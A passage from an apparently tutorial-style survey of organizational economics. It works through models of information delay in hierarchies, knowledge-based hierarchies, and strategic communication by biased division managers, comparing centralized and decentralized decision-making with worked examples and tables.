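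Limits on processing can nevertheless be a reason to spread authority. Radner argues that it is inefficient for every decision in a large organization to draw on everything the organization knows, because using more information costs more and takes longer. Each decision should use only the information that matters most to it. No individual can handle all the information this requires across decisions, so different people will make different decisions using different information. In Hart and Moore's *On the Design of Hierarchies* (2005), a firm's owners have the right to decide everything but lack the time to do so. They therefore delegate authority to subordinates, who are also short of time and delegate further.

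### Stale information at the center

In the two-division model, delay raises headquarters' expected loss. Suppose that local conditions drift, so that each has a correlation of 0.95 with its own value a week earlier. Headquarters receives exact and honest reports, but it is busy with many other divisions, and the reports are L weeks old by the time it acts. The share of the variance it does not know is then S = 1 − 0.95²ᴸ, and at δ = 1 its expected loss is 0.4 + 0.6S, as with a noisy channel. The loss is 0.46 if the reports are one week old, 0.60 at four weeks and 0.74 at eight. Managers who never talk but act on current knowledge of their own markets lose 0.67, so headquarters does worse than they do once its information is six weeks old.

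Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, builds a theory of hierarchy on this effect. A firm allocates a resource, such as capital, among shops whose needs keep changing. A hierarchy of offices combines information about the shops and passes it up. Budgets pass down, and each office divides its own among its subordinates. An office with s subordinates, whose information is L periods old, contributes (s − 1)bᴸ to the firm's payoff, measured in units of the environment's volatility. Here b is between 0 and 1, and is lower when conditions change faster. Collecting the information and dividing the budget takes a fixed time plus an amount that grows with the logarithm of s, as in Radner's model.

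Suppose the firm has 16 shops, b is 0.8, and an office with s subordinates takes 1 + log₂s periods. A single central office then acts on information that is 5 periods old and contributes 15 × 0.8⁵, or 4.9, out of the 15 that instant information would allow. Suppose instead that there are four offices between the center and the shops, each responsible for four shops. Their information is only 3 periods old, and together they contribute 12 × 0.8³, or 6.1. The center now divides the budget only among the four offices. Its information is 6 periods old because it passes through them first, so the center adds 3 × 0.8⁶, or 0.8. The total of 6.9 is about 40 percent higher than with the single office, even though the center's information is one period older.

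The middle offices in this hierarchy process information and also decide how to divide their budgets. Their advantage is that they can do so without waiting for figures from other offices' shops. This advantage shrinks if conditions change slowly. With b = 0.99, the single office contributes 14.3 and the two-tier hierarchy 14.5, and the difference of 0.2 may not cover the extra managers' pay. Van Zandt finds more generally that the faster the environment changes, the smaller and more internally decentralized the best hierarchies are. *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* emphasizes that delay in computation is enough to produce this result, even without communication costs.

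Delay also helps to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Van Zandt and Radner point out that a large firm that sets one total output must first combine its divisions' forecasts, and by then they are older than the forecasts on which a small firm would have acted. The large firm could copy several small ones only by skipping this step, which would in effect split it into separate firms. But when information about one market also helps to predict the others, large firms can spread its cost over more decisions, and the returns to size may increase. In the 2002 model, putting separate hierarchies under a common head always adds some value if managers cost nothing. If managers must be paid, the head of a large enough hierarchy adds less value than his office costs, because his information is so old.

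Adding people does not always mean that decisions use more recent data. In an earlier version of their paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1996) note that a manager cannot read current data while reading a subordinate's report. Radner's batch of 40 numbers does not show this tradeoff, because all the data arrive at once.

### Managers who choose what to learn

In the models so far, a subtotal contains everything the next person needs to know. But a manager may spend days studying a factory's costs and still be unable to put what he has learned into a memo. In Geanakoplos and Milgrom's *A theory of hierarchies based on limited managerial attention* (1988), managers choose what to know as well as what to do, and have a limited ability to understand subtle messages.

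In one model, a firm divides production among units with uncertain costs. A manager can study a unit, and his error shrinks in proportion to his ability and the time he spends. He cannot pass on what he learns. He can only tell each subordinate how much to produce, and the subordinate then divides that amount among the units below him. A single manager with 12 hours can study each of 12 units for one hour. If three division managers with 12 hours each split the units equally, they can study each one for three hours, which cuts the errors to a third. The head can then spend all his time dividing production among the three divisions.

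So authority moves down the hierarchy because knowledge that takes time to acquire cannot be passed up. Garicano and Prat report that a firm should employ more managers of this kind when information is more valuable and fewer when managers are more expensive. The best number of managers first rises with their ability and then falls, because managers with little ability save the firm less than their wages, while a few excellent ones achieve nearly all the possible savings.

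### Common problems and rare ones

Garicano (2000) studies who in a firm should learn what. Workers encounter both common and rare problems as they produce. Learning to solve a kind of problem is costly, and a worker who cannot solve one may ask someone else, which takes up that person's time. In the resulting structure, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others up to specialists, who pass the rarest ones further up. This resembles management by exception in team theory, but here the firm also chooses what each person knows.

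Suppose each worker faces one problem a day, and a solved problem is worth 1. Eighty percent of the problems are common and 20 percent are rare. Learning the common ones costs 0.1 per person per day, and learning the rare ones costs 0.3. An expert takes half a day to answer a question. An expert who answers only questions about rare problems can then support ten workers, who together send two a day. The team of 11 solves ten problems a day and spends 1.3 on learning, which leaves 8.7, or 0.79 per person. The first row of the table compares this with three alternatives, and the other two rows change one cost at a time.

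| Net output per head | Everyone learns everything | Workers learn common problems, nobody helps | Experts handle the rare problems | Experts handle all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Learning costs a quarter as much | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| A question takes a tenth of the time | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

When learning becomes easy, it is best for everyone to learn everything, and separate experts are no longer needed. When asking questions becomes easy, the workers learn nothing and refer every problem to an expert, who can now support 20 of them. Both changes are improvements in technology, but the first moves decisions down to the workers and the second moves them up to the experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg extend the idea to a whole economy in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006) and likewise find that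 the two kinds of progress have opposite effects on organization and on wage inequality.

The solution to one worker's problem never has to fit the solution to another's, so the workers effectively have no need to coordinate. This hierarchy exists only to reduce the amount of learning required. A firm may therefore have a busy center that everyone turns to for answers even though its divisions have nothing to coordinate.

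### Whether better technology favors the center

Faster processing helps the center if nothing else changes. In Van Zandt's model, managers who work twice as fast act on information half as old, and the best hierarchies become larger and less internally decentralized. But competitors get the same technology, and Van Zandt and Radner point out that each firm's environment then changes faster too, which makes delay more harmful. If managers and markets both become twice as fast, the two effects on the value of the center's information cancel exactly in Van Zandt's formula, and the firm saves only managers' time.

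Easier transmission is less helpful to a center that is short of time to read. Radner remarked in 1996 that it had become much easier to send and receive memos and papers than to process them. In his model sending already takes no time, so a faster network would not shorten the delay. In Garicano's model easier communication does favor the center, but there it means that experts spend less time on each question, including the time they need to understand it.

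Information technology favors local decisions when it makes knowledge easier to acquire, as a database does for a worker looking up an answer, and central decisions when it makes knowledge easier to transmit, as a telephone line to an expert does. Much information technology does both, so its overall effect is hard to predict. Van Zandt and Radner cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that links information technology to smaller firms and to more decentralized decisions within firms. They acknowledge that this may contradict their view that slow processing limits centralized decisions, but suggest that firms in fast-changing markets may choose both to invest in technology and to decentralize. Garicano's distinction between acquiring and transmitting knowledge suggests another possible explanation, that the technology of the time reduced the effort of finding things out more than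 the effort of asking someone else.

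## What managers tell headquarters and what they tell each other

Suppose now that reading and computing take no time, but the managers again favor their own divisions (λ above 1/2). The residual variance share S then depends on what the managers choose to say, which depends on how they expect the listener to act. Alonso and colleagues therefore solve for the decisions first and then for the messages.

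### Decisions, given what the listener believes

m1 and m2 are the listener's best estimates of θ1 and θ2 after the messages. Headquarters puts them into the full-information formula. For each division's decision, it therefore puts a weight of (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) on the estimate of that division's own condition and the rest on the estimate of the other division's. The weight on the division's own condition falls from 1 at δ = 0 towards 1/2 as δ grows.

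Under decentralization, manager 1 still chooses d1 = [λθ1 + δE(d2)] / (λ + δ), which mixes his own condition with the design he expects from manager 2. Manager 2 reasons in the same way, but has to use m1 because he does not know θ1. Both managers know what the messages conveyed, so each can solve the two rules together. Manager 1 then expects

E(d2) = [δm1 + (λ + δ)m2] / (λ + 2δ)

When λ = δ = 1 and manager 1's message raises manager 2's estimate of θ1 by one unit, manager 2 raises his design, d2, by a third of a unit. Headquarters would respond to the same message by raising d1 by 0.6 and d2 by 0.4.

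### Why every manager exaggerates

With λ and δ still equal to 1, suppose American tastes are at 2 and Japanese tastes are at their average of zero. If headquarters believes the truth, it chooses designs of 1.2 and 0.8, and the American division loses 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. If the American manager convinced headquarters that his market's tastes were at 3, the designs would be 1.8 and 1.2, and his division would lose only 0.40. Exaggerating beyond 3 would increase the loss. At a belief of 4, it is back to 0.80, because his own design overshoots and the gap between the designs has widened.

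The American manager would exaggerate much more to the Japanese manager. If the Japanese manager believes the truth, he chooses 0.67, the American manager chooses 1.33, and the American division loses 0.89. If the Japanese manager believes that American tastes are at 6, he chooses 2, and the American manager can then choose 2 as well and lose nothing.

In general, manager 1 would like the listener to believe (1 + b)θ1, where b measures his exaggeration. To find b for reports to headquarters, write v for the belief he induces and w for the weight (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ). On average he expects θ2 to be zero, so the part of his loss that depends on v is

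λ(wv − θ1)² + (1 − λ)(1 − w)²v² + δ(2w − 1)²v²

This is smallest at v = λ(1 + 2δ)θ1/(λ + δ). The same steps with the managers' own decision rules give v = λ(λ + 2δ)θ1/[λ(1 − λ) + δ]. Subtracting θ1 and dividing by it gives

toward headquarters: b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)

toward the other manager: b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / [λ(1 − λ) + δ]

Both are zero at λ = 1/2, when the managers are a team. At λ = δ = 1 they are 1/2 and 2, as in the example.

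### Reports that reveal only an interval

A listener who knows that managers exaggerate cannot correct for it by scaling their reports down. If headquarters took a report of 3 to mean 2, a manager whose market was at 2 would report 4.5 to make headquarters believe 3. Exact reports are believable only at zero, where a manager has nothing to exaggerate.

The higher the taste in a manager's market, the more he gains from raising the recipient's belief about it. If he prefers the higher of two beliefs when the taste is 2, he also prefers it when the taste is 3. In every equilibrium, his message therefore reveals only the interval in which the taste lies.

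Since tastes are uniformly distributed, here between −s and s, the listener's estimate is the midpoint of the interval. Let c, a and e be three successive cutoffs, counting outwards from zero. A manager whose market is exactly at a must be indifferent between the messages on either side. His loss grows with the square of the distance between the listener's belief and the belief he wants, (1 + b)a, so that value must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires

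e − a = (a − c) + 4ba

Each interval is wider than the one inside it by 4b times the cutoff between them. In the example from Crawford and Sobel, each interval was wider than the last by a constant 0.2, so only three could fit. Here managers have no incentive to exaggerate at zero, so infinitely many intervals can fit, and they get narrower towards the middle.

With infinitely many intervals, each cutoff is a fixed fraction r of the next one out. Putting c = ra and e = a/r into the condition gives r + 1/r = 2 + 4b, so

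r = 1 + 2b − 2√(b(1 + b))

An interval from ra to a leaves a variance of (1 − r)²a²/12. Averaging over all the intervals and dividing by the original variance, s²/3, gives

S = (1 − r)² / [4(1 + r + r²)] = b / (3 + 4b)

When λ = δ = 1, r is 0.268 for reports to headquarters and 0.101 for messages between managers, and S is 0.10 and 0.18 respectively. If tastes range from −10 to 10, the positive cutoffs for reports to headquarters are 2.68, 0.72, 0.19 and so on. If the American taste is 2, headquarters learns that it lies between 0.72 and 2.68 and estimates 1.70. The positive cutoffs for messages between managers are 1.01, 0.10 and so on, so the Japanese manager learns only that the American taste is above 1.01. He estimates 5.5, as he would if it were 9.

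The managers thus tell each other little more than the direction of their tastes 90 percent of the time. Their messages still remove more than four-fifths of the variance, because direction alone removes three-quarters of it. S in this equilibrium therefore never exceeds 1/4, however strongly the managers want to exaggerate.

### The choice among equilibria

The same condition on cutoffs allows many other equilibria. In one of them, the listener ignores all messages and the managers have no reason to put any information into them. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that such a "babbling" equilibrium always exists. In the two-division model there is also an equilibrium for every finite number of messages. At λ = δ = 1, the residual variance shares are:

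| Messages available to each manager | S, to headquarters | S, between managers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.183 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.182 |

Alonso and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with infinitely many messages yields the highest expected joint profit whether decisions are centralized or decentralized, and they think it is reasonable to assume that a firm will settle on it. Antić and Persico observe that applied papers usually select the most informative equilibrium because it is best for both sides before anyone learns the facts.

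Other economists have looked for stronger reasons to select the most informative equilibrium than that it is desirable. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, require that a sender who observes the lowest possible value would not prefer to reveal it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, under a common regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most distinct actions meets this requirement. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also argue for informative equilibria. They assume that senders who observe higher values send higher messages, and show that only one equilibrium then survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies. Players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior also converge to that equilibrium.

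These arguments do not directly apply to managers who exaggerate in both directions. For example, applying the test of Chen and colleagues to a manager whose market is exactly at zero would not rule out babbling, because the listener already believes it is at zero. So a firm could end up with uninformative reports. It can avoid this without an elaborate language, since four messages convey almost as much as infinitely many. But if managers only ever say "high" or "low", headquarters learns no more than a peer would, and the need for coordination does not affect either channel.

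### One round of talk

The model allows only a single round of simultaneous messages, but Aumann and Hart (2003) show in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. For example, the two sides can create a lottery that neither controls by each naming heads or tails at the same moment and checking whether they match. If the result determines what happens later in the conversation, the speaker faces a risk that can make him willing to reveal more at the start.

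Back-and-forth talk is less promising when both sides hold relevant information, as the two managers do. The research project description *Collaborative Research The Art of Conversation* mentions many circumstances in which back-and-forth talk adds no information. So it is unclear whether longer conversations would help headquarters or the managers more.

Alonso and colleagues defend their assumption of a single round of communication. They argue that nobody knows the best way to organize communication even in Crawford and Sobel's simplest example, and that a firm cannot structure informal communication anyway. The second argument also counts against the assumption, because such a firm could not make its managers stop talking after one round.

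The order of speaking also matters. Suppose manager 1 hears manager 2's message before sending his own. The derivation above still works if every taste is measured from m2 rather than zero. Manager 1 now exaggerates his distance from m2, and his intervals are narrowest near m2. Since m2 is usually away from the middle of the range, more of his possible tastes fall into wide intervals. If manager 2's message is as informative as before, the residual share for manager 1 rises on average from S to S(2 − S). At λ = δ = 1, it rises from 0.10 to 0.19 at headquarters and from 0.18 to 0.33 between managers. Headquarters would therefore do better to collect both reports before the managers hear each other's.

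### Why headquarters hears more than a peer

A false report to headquarters also changes the design for the manager's own market. In the example, the American manager wanted his Japanese colleague to believe that American tastes were at 6. If headquarters believed this, it would choose designs of 3.6 and 2.4, and the American division would lose 4.0, five times as much as if he had told the truth. This loss limits how far he wants to exaggerate to headquarters. When he talks to a peer, he still sets his own design afterwards, using what he knows, so the false message directly changes only the Japanese design.

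Alonso and colleagues attribute the difference to the listener's interests. Headquarters cares about both divisions, while manager 2 favors his own, so manager 1's interests are closer to headquarters' than to manager 2's. Own-division bias also harms communication more between managers, because both the speaker and the listener are biased. At δ = 1, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.75 raises S from 0.036 to 0.069 at headquarters, and from 0.064 to 0.124 between managers.

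As a result, Alonso and colleagues note, headquarters can be better informed about local conditions than the division managers, although it observes nothing itself. Headquarters has a residual share of S for each of the two markets, while a manager knows his own market perfectly but has a larger S for the other. With λ = 1, headquarters has the smaller total whenever δ is below about 0.81. At δ = 0.1, for example, the total is 0.054 for headquarters and 0.234 for either manager.

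This advantage requires decisions that can vary by degree. Li, Yang and Zhang (2016), in *Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information*, study choices between two options. For example, two divisions of an American company each decide whether to open an office in London or Paris. One prefers London and the other Paris. Each privately knows how much its preferred city is worth to it, a number between 0 and 1, and both lose something if they choose different cities.

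If that cost is at least 1/2, an impartial center always puts both offices in the same city. It would like to pick the city whose supporter cares more, but then each division would claim the strongest possible preference, so the center learns nothing. Divisions that decide for themselves can communicate better. When they make equally strong claims, they may end up in different cities, and this risk discourages a division with a mild preference from overstating it.

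Li and colleagues find that a center that cannot commit can sustain at most two messages, while peers can use infinitely many. Communication between peers is more informative when the loss from choosing different cities is large. When the loss is small, the comparison is less clear, because the center's two messages are then relatively informative. So headquarters does not always hear more than a peer. It does in the two-division model, because a manager who exaggerates risks getting a design that is too extreme for his own market.

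### A greater need for coordination

The need for coordination has opposite effects on communication with headquarters and communication between managers. The table gives the results for purely selfish managers (λ = 1). Its second and third columns show how far a design moves when the listener's estimate of θ1 rises by one unit.

| δ | Headquarters' change in d1 | Manager 2's change in d2 | b, to headquarters | b, between managers | S, to headquarters | S, between managers |
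|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.137 | 0.149 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

When δ is small, headquarters fits each design closely to the reported taste. That is nearly what the manager wants, so he has little reason to exaggerate. As δ grows, headquarters increasingly imposes a compromise between the two markets. The manager expects this and exaggerates to pull the compromise towards his own market, so his reports become less informative.

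When δ is small, managers hardly respond to each other's messages. Manager 2 fits his design to his own market and moves it by only 0.08 for each unit of taste that manager 1 claims, so manager 1 would have to claim twelve times his true taste to get the design he wants from manager 2. As δ grows, manager 2 cares more about avoiding a mismatch and responds more. Manager 1 then needs to exaggerate less, and his messages become more believable.

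As δ grows without limit, managers and headquarters both choose the average of the two estimated tastes. A message then has the same effect whoever receives it, so both values of S approach (2λ − 1)/(8λ − 1), which is 1/7 when λ = 1. At the low-δ end of the table, the messages between managers are poor, but the managers also have little use for them. Better communication with headquarters does not by itself make centralization more profitable, because a manager who keeps his decision right can still use everything he knows about his own market.

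More divisions also increase the need for coordination, but with a different effect on what managers tell each other. Yang (2012), in *Firm Size, Strategic Communication, and Organization*, extends the model to any number of divisions, each of which must fit its design to all the others. He finds that adding divisions worsens communication both with headquarters and between managers. At λ = δ = 1, going from two divisions to ten raises S from 0.10 to 0.19 for communication with headquarters and from 0.18 to 0.23 between managers.

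A design that has to fit nine others responds less to any one manager's message, so each manager has more reason to exaggerate. As the firm adds divisions, communication with headquarters deteriorates faster than communication between managers, but headquarters always keeps some of its advantage. In this example, S approaches 0.22 at headquarters and 0.25 between managers. So even if two firms both have a great need for coordination, managers in a firm with two divisions and a large δ will be relatively frank with each other, while those in a firm with many divisions and a small δ will be much less so.

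## When centralized decisions win and when decentralized decisions win

Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but headquarters also depends more on what it hears. Which structure earns more depends on how much is lost to poor information and, if the managers decide, to their bias.

Write Sv for the residual variance share in vertical communication and Sh for the share in horizontal communication. Let F stand for the unavoidable loss under full information, 2δ/(1 + 4δ). As in the team calculation, headquarters loses F on the part of the tastes that it has learned and the whole variance of the rest. Per unit of total variance, centralization therefore loses

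(1 − Sv)F + Sv

The managers handle the learned part less well than headquarters, because each gives too little weight to the other division's losses. But manager 1 can still use the part that only he knows. He adds λ/(λ + δ) of it to his design, which leaves some adaptation loss and opens a gap between the designs. Decentralization loses

(1 − Sh)G + Sh·H

G = 2δ(δ + λ²) / (λ + 2δ)²

H = δ(δ + 2λ²) / (λ + δ)²

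At λ = 1/2, G equals F. For a larger λ, G − F is the loss from biased decisions, and (H − G)Sh is the loss from imperfect communication. These formulas are rearranged from those in Alonso and colleagues. The table applies them to five cases, with rounded entries.

| λ | δ | Unavoidable loss | Headquarters: poor information | Centralization, total | Managers: biased decisions | Managers: poor information | Decentralization, total |
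|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.021 | 0.421 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.420 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.041 | 0.441 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.448 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.023 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.460 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.488 | 0.070 | 0.558 | 0.011 | 0.073 | 0.572 |

When λ = δ = 1, headquarters wins by 0.04 because it gives both divisions equal weight. It does so even though poor information hurts it slightly more than it hurts the managers, 0.060 against 0.056, since headquarters has no knowledge of its own.

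### The exact result

Suppose λ is above 1/2 and δ is positive and finite. Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralization then wins at every δ if λ is no greater than 17/28, or about 0.607. It also wins at every such λ if δ is below about 0.193. Centralization wins only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large enough, and the more biased the managers are, the less need for coordination it takes. Solving their formula for the point at which the two structures break even gives:

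| Own-division bias λ | 17/28 or less | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization wins if δ exceeds | never | 3.7 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The two structures perform equally well in three cases. At λ = 1/2 the managers share the same goal as headquarters, so they tell the truth to headquarters and to each other, and they make the decisions headquarters would make. At δ = 0 a manager has no reason to mislead headquarters, because it chooses the design he would have chosen himself. As δ grows without limit, both the decisions and the messages become the same under the two structures.

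The number 17/28 comes from the approach to this last tie. When δ is large, centralization's lead is approximately

λ(2λ − 1)(4λ − 1)(28λ − 17) / [4(8λ − 1)²δ]

The lead shrinks in proportion to 1/δ, and its sign depends only on whether λ is above 17/28.

### Why slightly biased managers should decide

A slight bias hardly affects the quality of the managers' decisions, because near the optimum the loss from a distorted decision grows with the square of the distortion. But the residual variance shares grow in proportion to the bias. So when λ is just above 1/2, nearly all the avoidable loss comes from communication, and the comparison becomes the team-theory question of whether headquarters' information is better by enough to make up for its lack of local knowledge.

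The team calculation showed that headquarters needs messages (1 + 1/(2δ))² times as precise as the managers' messages to each other, or 2.25 times at δ = 1. With a slight bias, the messages it receives are only

(1/2 + δ)² / [δ(1/4 + δ)]

times as precise, or 1.8 times at δ = 1. The required ratio exceeds the actual one by a factor of 1 + 1/(4δ), whatever the value of δ. At δ = 10, headquarters would need messages 1.10 times as precise and gets messages 1.08 times as precise. It comes close, but it never catches up.

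Alonso and colleagues see this as a new basis for the "Delegation Principle", an old management rule that gives decision rights to the best informed managers if their incentives are good enough. Its defenders usually argued that local knowledge is physically hard to transmit, an argument that easier communication would weaken. In this model, communication takes no time or effort, and the rule still holds because a small bias distorts what managers say more than what they decide.

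A larger bias reverses this. At δ = 1, raising λ from 0.6 to 1 roughly triples the managers' loss from poor information, from 0.017 to 0.056, but increases the loss from biased decisions almost 20-fold.

### How little is often at stake

Many of these differences are very small. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, decentralization reduces the loss by 0.002 out of 0.42, or less than half a percent. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 10, it reduces the loss by less than 0.0001. Decentralization can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, but a firm in the model then has almost no reason to prefer one structure to the other. A modest saving on headquarters staff or a slightly faster decision would outweigh the difference.

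Reducing the managers' bias can lower the loss more than centralizing the decisions. Suppose λ = δ = 1 and the managers decide. Centralizing would lower the loss from 0.500 to 0.460, while reducing λ to 0.75 and keeping the decisions with the managers would lower it to 0.448. Under centralization, the same reduction in λ lowers the loss by only 0.019, because headquarters' decisions are already unbiased and only its information improves.

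The ranking also depends on how finely managers can communicate. The table of losses uses the equilibrium with infinitely many messages. If managers can only say "high" or "low", both residual shares are 1/4. At λ = δ = 1, the loss is then 0.55 under centralization and 0.52 under decentralization, so decentralization is better. With three messages, centralization is better again, with a loss of 0.48 compared with 0.50. Centralization's advantage in this case therefore depends on managers having more than two messages, which the firm may or may not develop.

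### Where the simple argument for centralizing fails

The contrast between Hayek and Chandler suggested centralizing when coordination is very important (when δ is large). That advice depends on the assumptions that headquarters is better at coordinating, that managers are better at adapting, and that headquarters' advantage matters more as coordination becomes more important.

To test this, split each total into its adaptation loss and its coordination loss, with the squared gap between the designs already multiplied by its weight of 2δ:

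| λ | δ | Adaptation loss, centralization | Adaptation loss, decentralization | Coordination loss, centralization | Coordination loss, decentralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.344 | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.074 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.388 | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.548 | 0.509 | 0.010 | 0.063 |

Alonso and colleagues prove that, for all values of λ and δ, centralization never has a lower adaptation loss or a higher coordination loss than decentralization.

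The next premise, that headquarters' strength is worth more when δ is larger, holds only up to a point. With selfish managers, the coordination advantage of centralization rises from 0.046 at δ = 0.1 to 0.201 at δ = 1, then falls to 0.053 at δ = 10. The same mismatch does a hundred times as much harm at δ = 10 as at δ = 0.1, but the managers know this, so they move their designs closer together and communicate better. The extra mismatch they cause therefore shrinks almost as much as the harm from a given mismatch grows.

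The argument also assumes that the managers' adaptation advantage does not grow with δ, but it triples from 0.054 to 0.161 as δ rises from 0.1 to 1, partly because the reports to headquarters become less informative. The advantage then falls to 0.039 as δ rises further.

Both advantages rise and fall, so the result depends on which is larger, and that depends on the managers' bias, λ. At λ = 0.6, the adaptation advantage is larger at every δ. At λ = 1, the coordination advantage is larger once δ exceeds 0.193. The simple argument's conclusion is therefore right for firms with very biased managers, but its reasoning is wrong.

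### Selfish managers and a gap that rises and falls

Rantakari (2008) independently developed nearly the same model in *Governing Adaptation* and seems at first to disagree. For two equal divisions, he concludes that the common intuition "holds broadly true" that decentralization is better when the need for coordination is low and centralization is better when it is high.

The two papers' results are consistent, but they emphasize different parameter values. In his main analysis, Rantakari assumes that managers care only about their own divisions, which fixes λ at 1. He puts a weight r, between 0 and 1, on coordination and 1 − r on adaptation, so δ equals r/(1 − r). The switch at δ = 0.193 then corresponds to r = 0.16, and centralization wins over most of his range. Alonso and colleagues let λ vary and emphasize values near 1/2. When Rantakari relaxes his assumption, he too finds that decentralization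 always beats centralization if the conflict of interest is small enough. The two milder biases he illustrates, 0.7 and 0.55, lie on either side of 17/28.

His main point about equal divisions is that the gap between the structures is not monotone. In the two-division formulas with selfish managers, decentralization's lead grows from zero to a maximum of about 0.009 near δ = 0.07 and disappears at δ = 0.193. Centralization's lead then grows to about 0.041 near δ = 1.3, and falls to 0.014 at δ = 10 and 0.002 at δ = 100. A headquarters is therefore most useful when the need for coordination is moderate. If the need is very high, even selfish managers agree to coordinate, and if it is very low, there is little to gain from a headquarters.

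Rantakari gives a reason to doubt that centralization and decentralization perform equally well at very large δ. A manager who listens to his colleague also gives way to him, and the colleague, expecting this, sticks more closely to his own market's taste. With equal divisions and selfish managers, Rantakari's condition implies that once δ exceeds about 1.62, each manager would be better off if he could commit not to listen. If both did so at δ = 10, the loss under decentralization would rise from 0.57 to 0.99. Headquarters never wants to stop listening, because it cares only about joint profit, which better information always raises. So a firm that needs very close coordination may prefer to centralize to avoid this risk, even though the formulas show almost no difference.

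Two changes to the environment do not affect the ranking of the structures. First, if both markets become more volatile, every loss grows in the same proportion, so volatility alone is no reason to decentralize in this model. It was a reason in the models of delay, because headquarters' information went out of date sooner when the environment changed faster. Second, Rantakari lets a manager's own information sometimes be wrong. Everyone discounts that information in the same way, which adds the same amount to the loss under either structure.

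### More than two divisions

In his model with any number of divisions, Yang finds that large firms centralize only when the bias is large and δ is small, even though every added division creates more to coordinate. For example, under his decision rules with λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the managers win when there are two or three divisions, and headquarters wins when there are four or more. With ten, headquarters wins by 0.642 to 0.687. Each division still has little need to fit any one other division's design, but a selfish manager now neglects the losses he causes in nine other divisions.

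When δ is large and the bias is moderate, adding divisions instead favors decentralization. At λ = 0.62 and δ = 10, headquarters wins with two divisions and the managers win with ten, each time by less than 0.0001. Outside these two regions, Yang finds that the number of divisions does not change which structure wins. Decentralization always wins if the bias is small enough, and centralization always wins if the bias and δ are both large. Yang also lets the firm choose how many divisions to have. Firms with very biased managers and a large δ tend to be small and centralized, while those with a small bias and a small δ tend to be large and decentralized.

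### Other kinds of interdependence

Decentralization's advantage when managers are only slightly biased depends on what the divisions have to coordinate. In the two-division model, the designs should be close to each other. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), two divisions instead choose how much to produce, and each market has its own demand shocks. The outputs are complements if one division's output lowers the other's costs, for example when both use an input that gets cheaper with scale. They are substitutes if it raises those costs, for example when the divisions compete for the same managers' time.

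A number t between −1 and 1 measures the interdependence. If one division is expected to produce one more unit, the other changes its own output by |t| units, upwards for complements and downwards for substitutes. Suppose first that everyone is honest and each manager knows his own market perfectly. Let V be the variance of a demand shock that headquarters does not know, and W the variance that the other manager does not know. Apart from a common factor, the losses compared with full information are

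centralization: V / (1 − t²)

decentralization: t²W / (1 − t²)

Headquarters wins if t² is greater than V/W. If headquarters is missing 10 percent of the variance and the other manager is missing 18 percent, |t| has to exceed about 0.74. In this model, then, headquarters can adapt to local conditions better than the managers can, which never happens in the two-division model. In that model, stronger interdependence moves decisions under both designs towards a compromise, so each division responds less to its own market. With complements, higher demand in one market is a reason to produce more in both, and each increase justifies a further one, so the firm gains a great deal from a decision-maker who knows something about both markets.

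Alonso and colleagues find that when managers are slightly biased and communicate by cheap talk, centralization wins if the outputs are sufficiently strong complements. In their 2008 result, by contrast, decentralization always wins when managers are slightly biased. The earlier result still holds for substitutes.

In the honest version of the model, a firm that was indifferent between the two structures should centralize when competition makes its customers more sensitive to price. Greater price sensitivity makes adaptation more valuable, but it also increases |t|, because a given change in costs now has a larger effect on how much a division should produce. This result is a reason to doubt the common view that competition forces firms to react faster to local conditions and therefore to decentralize.

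### Different information

The formulas for F, G and H use only the variances of the local conditions, so for given values of Sv and Sh they hold for any distribution. But the values of Sv and Sh and the threshold of 17/28 come from the uniform distribution. A market where extreme tastes are rare would divide into different intervals and generally have a different threshold.

Independence between tastes in the two markets also matters. If tastes always moved together, each manager would know the other's market from his own, everyone would want the same design, and neither structure would incur a loss. If tastes were only partly correlated, each manager's observation would tell him something about the other's market, and headquarters could compare the two reports, so correlation would help both structures. In their 2015 paper, Alonso and colleagues deliberately keep the demand shocks independent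 because correlation would blur the difference between knowing one market in depth and knowing something about both.

The result is less robust when managers have to collect the information themselves. *When does centralization undermine adaptation?* (Liu and Migrow, 2022) models this case and also lets managers support their reports with evidence. In this model, centralization may always be the better structure if managers are certain how much weight headquarters gives to each division's performance.

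## Asymmetric and hybrid allocations of authority

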